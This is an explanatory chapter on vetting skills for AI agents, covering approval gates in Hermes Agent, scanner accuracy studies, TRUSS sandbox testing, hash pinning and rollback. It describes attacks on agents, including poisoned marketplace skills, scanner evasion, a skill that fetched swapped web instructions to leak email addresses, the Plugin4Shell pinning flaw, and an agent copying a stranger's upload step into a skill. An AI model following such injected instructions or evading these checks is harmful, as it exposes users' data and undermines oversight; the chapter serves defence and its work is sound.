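Locking the skills folder protects the company only until someone needs to change a skill. Skill D will keep proposing edits, and employees will want to install skills that other people wrote. *Admission* is the step at which a person or the harness accepts a new or changed skill for use. A thorough version has eight parts, some of which rely on a *hash*, a fingerprint of a file's contents like AlexClaw's checksums:

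| Part | What it can catch | What gets past it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stage the change outside the library | Nothing by itself, but the change can't run before someone checks it | Writes that don't go through the staging tool |
| Show the difference from the current version | A new command, destination or permission | Harm that depends on files that didn't change |
| Scan the files | Known dangerous patterns, exposed passwords, hidden characters | Unfamiliar wording, and anything outside the package |
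| Test in isolation | Harmful actions that appear only when an agent follows the skill | Behaviour that the test tasks don't trigger |
| Approve | Changes that make no sense for the business | Whatever the reviewer skims or misunderstands |
| Record a hash | Nothing yet, but later checks need it | Nothing yet |
| Verify the hash at load | Any change to the files since approval | Harm that was already there, and material the skill fetches later |
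| Allow rollback | Faults that someone notices later | Effects the skill has already had |

A reviewer should have the scan and test results before deciding whether to approve a skill. If the skill changes after it is scanned, even to correct a typo, all the checks have to be repeated, because the earlier results are for a different version from the one that will run.

### Hermes Agent's approval gate

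Hermes Agent has a gate, off by default, that stages skill changes, shows the differences and asks for approval. When a user turns it on, every write through the `skill_manage` tool waits in a pending folder. This covers new skills, edits, deletions and changes to supporting files, whether they come from a conversation or from the background review. The harness stages writes even when the user is present because, according to Nous Research, a SKILL.md is too large to review in the middle of a conversation.

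Pending changes survive a restart. The user can list them with one-line descriptions, view the full diff of each, and approve or reject it.

Suppose the agent tries to add the forum post's upload step to `weekly-report`. With the gate on, Monday's run uses the old version unless the user has approved the new one. A comparison of the two versions would show the user the added step and its web address. It probably wouldn't show that the advice came from a stranger, because Hermes Agent's skills are supposed to leave out how a rule came about. If the gate also showed the source of each change, this one would be much easier to reject.

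Users can also approve changes they haven't fully read. Hermes Agent shortens long diffs in chat apps, so someone approving from a phone may see only part of an edit. Users can also approve all pending changes with a single command.

The gate covers only `skill_manage`. If the agent can write to the skills folder from its terminal, it can change a skill without creating a pending entry. If it can write to the pending folder, it might alter a change after the user has read it. Both folders and the configuration file that turns on the gate therefore need to be protected paths.

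The content scanner for skills the agent writes is a separate setting from the gate and is also off by default. It checks skills automatically but doesn't require a person's approval, so a user who wants both automatic checks and human review needs to turn on both settings.

Hermes Agent is stricter with skills from online hubs. It quarantines the whole package and scans it before installation. A user can override milder findings, but not a verdict of "dangerous". But the skills the agent writes itself can also contain text from web pages, not just its own ideas, and by default that text enters the library without this scan.

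### What scanners find

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as skills with only instructions.

Most of these skills were probably not malicious. The count includes deliberately harmful code, careless code and risky patterns such as overly broad file access, and the researchers acknowledge that their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. Security-testing skills had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate tools for probing a system resemble attacks.

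The scanner found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills. Liu and colleagues write that these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their definition also includes patterns that create an immediate risk without proving intent. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers had to exclude 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and marketplaces and users probably remove malicious skills more often than others.

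Security companies have tried to count malicious skills directly, mostly on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (about 12%), and by February 16, 2026, it had found 824 among more than 10,700 (just under 8%). Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed by early February were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. These companies sell protection against such attacks and counted during an active campaign on one marketplace, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

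Attacks continued after February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a July campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys and cloud credentials. The installation count doesn't show how many people or companies lost data.

Scanners also make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues' scanner was tested against labels people assigned by hand, 86.7% of its warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the flawed skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 1,100 of the 8,126 skills it flagged had no flaw, and it missed about 1,500 flawed ones. About one in 15 of the skills that passed would then contain a flaw.

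That estimate is for ordinary skills. An attacker can test a harmful skill against a scanner and keep revising it until it passes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the marketplace skills.sh. Harmful skills can also be hard to detect even when nobody has revised them to pass a scanner. In the SkillJack experiments, a judge model flagged nearly all the poisoned records but only about one in nine of the skills made from them.

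Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless mistakes and known attacks. But a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe, especially if its author might have had access to the same scanner.

### Testing a skill before storing it

Some harm becomes visible only when an agent follows a skill's instructions. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027), in *TRUSS*, a paper for a conference in July 2027, describe a system that writes skills and tests them before storing them:

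1. A model writes the complete package, including any scripts. TRUSS freezes the package and records its hash.
2. A static check compares the skill's claims with its source material and examines the files against nine safety properties. One limits access to authorised data, for example, and another requires that the skill leave nothing behind after its task. If the files alone can't settle a question, TRUSS passes it on to the test run.
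3. A test agent loads the skill in a disposable sandbox with invented data. Commands have no network access, and web requests go to mock services. Software between the agent and its tools checks every requested action. If it blocks an action, the attempt still counts against the skill.
4. A model revises the parts of the skill that caused any failure. The revised package gets a new hash and goes back to the static check. If TRUSS reaches its limit on revisions, it leaves the skill uncertified and keeps a record of the remaining problems.

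The researchers define a skill's usefulness as the average improvement over the same agent without it:

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[U(x,s) - U(x,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $U(x,s)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent does task $x$ with skill $s$, and $\varnothing$ means no skill. If $R_j(s)$ is the probability that the agent violates safety property $j$ while using the skill, the aim is to find the skill with the highest value of

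$$F(s) - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j(s)$$

where $J$ is the number of properties and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. This would be a poor rule for admission by itself. With nine properties and $\lambda = 1$, a skill that leaked data on every run, and broke no other rule, would lose only 0.11. A gain of 12 percentage points in completed tasks would outweigh that. TRUSS's rule for certifying a skill is stricter, since it requires the system to resolve every applicable safety question in the scenarios it tested.

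| Test | Comparison | With TRUSS |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Detecting 84 skills with harmful instructions, mixed with 84 clean versions | A model's judgement found 16; the static check found 79 | Found all 84, with no false alarms |
| Repairing skills in 155 attack cases, run by GPT-5.5 | 60 attacks worked before repair | 30 worked |
| The same cases, run by GPT-5.4 | 72 worked before repair | 46 worked |
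| Completing 187 tasks | 32 with no skill; 56 with a model's unrevised skill | 99 |
| Passing safety probes on those tasks | 95 with no skill; 141 with the unrevised skill | 187 |

The detection result shows the value of running a skill, because the test run corrected every mistake the static check had made, and there may have been many. Zhang and colleagues report that 81.55% of the static check's warnings were right (its precision), but no whole number of warnings gives that percentage when 79 are correct. The figure does match the share of all 168 skills that the check classified correctly. If that is what it measures, the check raised false alarms on 26 of the 84 clean skills.

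The repair result better shows what TRUSS can do against a determined attack, because the benchmark's own verifier decided whether each attack worked. Half of the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.5 still worked after repair. No attack that had failed before repair worked afterwards. GPT-5.5 completed 98 tasks with the repaired skills, but the attack also succeeded in 16 of them, and those 16 would have passed a test that checked only whether the task was completed. The researchers don't report how many tasks the agents completed before repair, so it's hard to tell how much the repairs reduced the skills' usefulness.

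The perfect score on the safety probes is less convincing because the three probes used the same sort of monitoring that TRUSS uses to revise its skills. TRUSS was therefore partly optimising for the test it was scored on.

In the sales example, TRUSS would probably catch the upload step, because the monitoring would show invented sales figures going to an outside website. It might miss a rule that deletes empty rows, unless one of the test spreadsheets included a region whose figures were late. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which scenarios they test and which model runs the skill. A malicious script could also avoid detection by waiting for a certain date or behaving differently when it detects a sandbox.

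### How much can a person review?

A person can judge things that a scanner or test can't, such as whether the company has any reason to send sales figures to a particular address. But people who see a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them. Liu and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" as one reason users approve more than they realise, but didn't measure it.

Frequent revisions, like Hermes Agent's in the simulated shop, and false alarms both make this more likely. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes and one is harmful. A scanner with the error rates TRUSS's static check seems to have had would produce about 32 warnings, at most one of them real, so a reviewer could easily learn to ignore them.

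If someone downloaded 100 skills from a marketplace where 12% are malicious, as in Koi's first count, the same scanner would produce just under 40 warnings. Of those, 11 would be real, so the warnings would be worth reading. This supports Hermes Agent's choice to scan downloads by default but not the agent's own edits, though the case is weaker when the agent learns from untrusted pages.

An approval can also cover far more than the user intended. Liu and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that was presented as an image converter but could download and run ransomware. Once a user approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. Li and colleagues count this lasting trust from a single approval among the most serious weaknesses in the design of skills.

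The company would do better to ask for approval less often and make each request more specific. Its reviewers should see every change that adds a script, an outside address or a permission, and every change to a skill that runs with more permissions than its editor has. For the notes that skill A can revise freely, automatic checks and an easy way to undo changes are probably enough.

### Approving exactly what will run

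Even a careful reviewer can judge only what exists at the time of the review. In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this with a skill advertised as a way to build landing pages with a Google design tool. The skill directed the agent to follow setup instructions on a web page that AIR controlled, rather than including them itself. At first, the page showed the tool's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, and a popular marketplace accepted it after a few days.

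AIR then replaced the page. Agents that followed the new instructions ran a script that sent the user's email address to the company. Nobody had edited the skill, so a hash of its files would still have matched.

AIR says about 26,000 agents ran the script. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September report on a separate flaw, claims that AIR "seized control" of those agents, which overstates a demonstration that collected only email addresses. The method is more credible than the number, because the scanners did examine only the files submitted to them.

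An approval therefore has to cover everything the skill will follow or execute, including stored copies of any web pages it relies on and any software its scripts download. Liu and colleagues rate a dependency without a fixed version as a low-severity problem, but the dependency's publisher can change what the skill does after it has been approved.

The skill's own files can also change if the agent keeps updating them from a repository. AIR counts 925 skills in use whose repositories someone had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents, though these are also the company's own figures. Red Hat's (2026) guide to securing Claude Code plugins describes updates without a fixed version or hash, so a user who reinstalls gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

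The usual remedy is to record a hash of the reviewed files. Let $x$ be the complete package at approval and $H$ a cryptographic hash function. The harness records $h = H(x)$. Later, before it runs a package $x'$, it computes a new hash and continues only if

$$H(x') = h$$

With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different package with the same hash, so a match means that the files haven't changed. Recording $h$ only helps if the harness also computes $H(x')$ and compares the two.

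Four widely used coding agents left out that comparison. Plugin marketplaces can *pin* a plugin to a commit, which is a saved version of a repository that Git identifies by its hash. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI used the hash to request the pinned commit but not to check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore get Git to supply different code, and the pin would still look correct.

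AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell and told all four vendors in June 2026, three months before publishing it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages and gave this status as of September 27:

| Agent | Status |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
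| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code don't mention the problem, so an administrator who relied on them might have put off the update. GitHub's documentation for Copilot says later changes to the repository don't affect pinned plugins, which is the assurance that the flaw undermined.

AIR estimates that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but this is an estimate of exposure, not of actual attacks. AIR says the swapped code could install without any action by the user, though an attacker would first have needed control of a plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, but its main technical point is sound. Even if a marketplace reviews and pins a plugin correctly, only the agent can check which code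 it is about to run.

Agents load skills in stages, so a script may run hours after the session begins. If the harness verifies the package only at the start, somebody could change the script before it runs. It is safer to copy the approved package to a read-only location and run everything from there, much as TRUSS does in its sandbox.

Hermes Agent records a hash for each skill it installs from a hub and uses the hash to detect local edits when the user updates skills. For skills in a project's repository, it asks the user once to trust the repository, then scans each skill before making it available and again whenever its content changes. An obviously dangerous change should fail the new scan, but a subtle one can load without anyone approving it, including in scheduled jobs that run in the repository. The signed quarantine that Wu and colleagues proposed after the EvoMal experiments would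 block both kinds of change until a curator signed the new version.

### Undoing a change

Some bad changes will pass every check, so the harness should keep earlier versions where the agent can't alter them. Rollback should restore the last approved version, which may not be the last one saved. If an agent adds a harmful step and then corrects a typo, undoing the most recent edit leaves the harmful step in place.

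Restoring an old version may cause problems too. Nous Research provides a command that restores a bundled skill to the version that came with Hermes Agent, but this also deletes every useful local edit. An earlier version might contain a flaw that a later one fixed. The company should be able to withdraw its approval of a version so that nobody can restore it by accident.

Restoring the file doesn't retrieve data that the skill has already sent out. It may also leave the harmful instructions in sessions that already loaded them and in other skills that an agent copied them into. If the harness logs each skill's hash every time it runs, the company can find every Monday on which the bad version of `weekly-report` ran, check where the sales figures went, and search the skills that the agent wrote afterwards.
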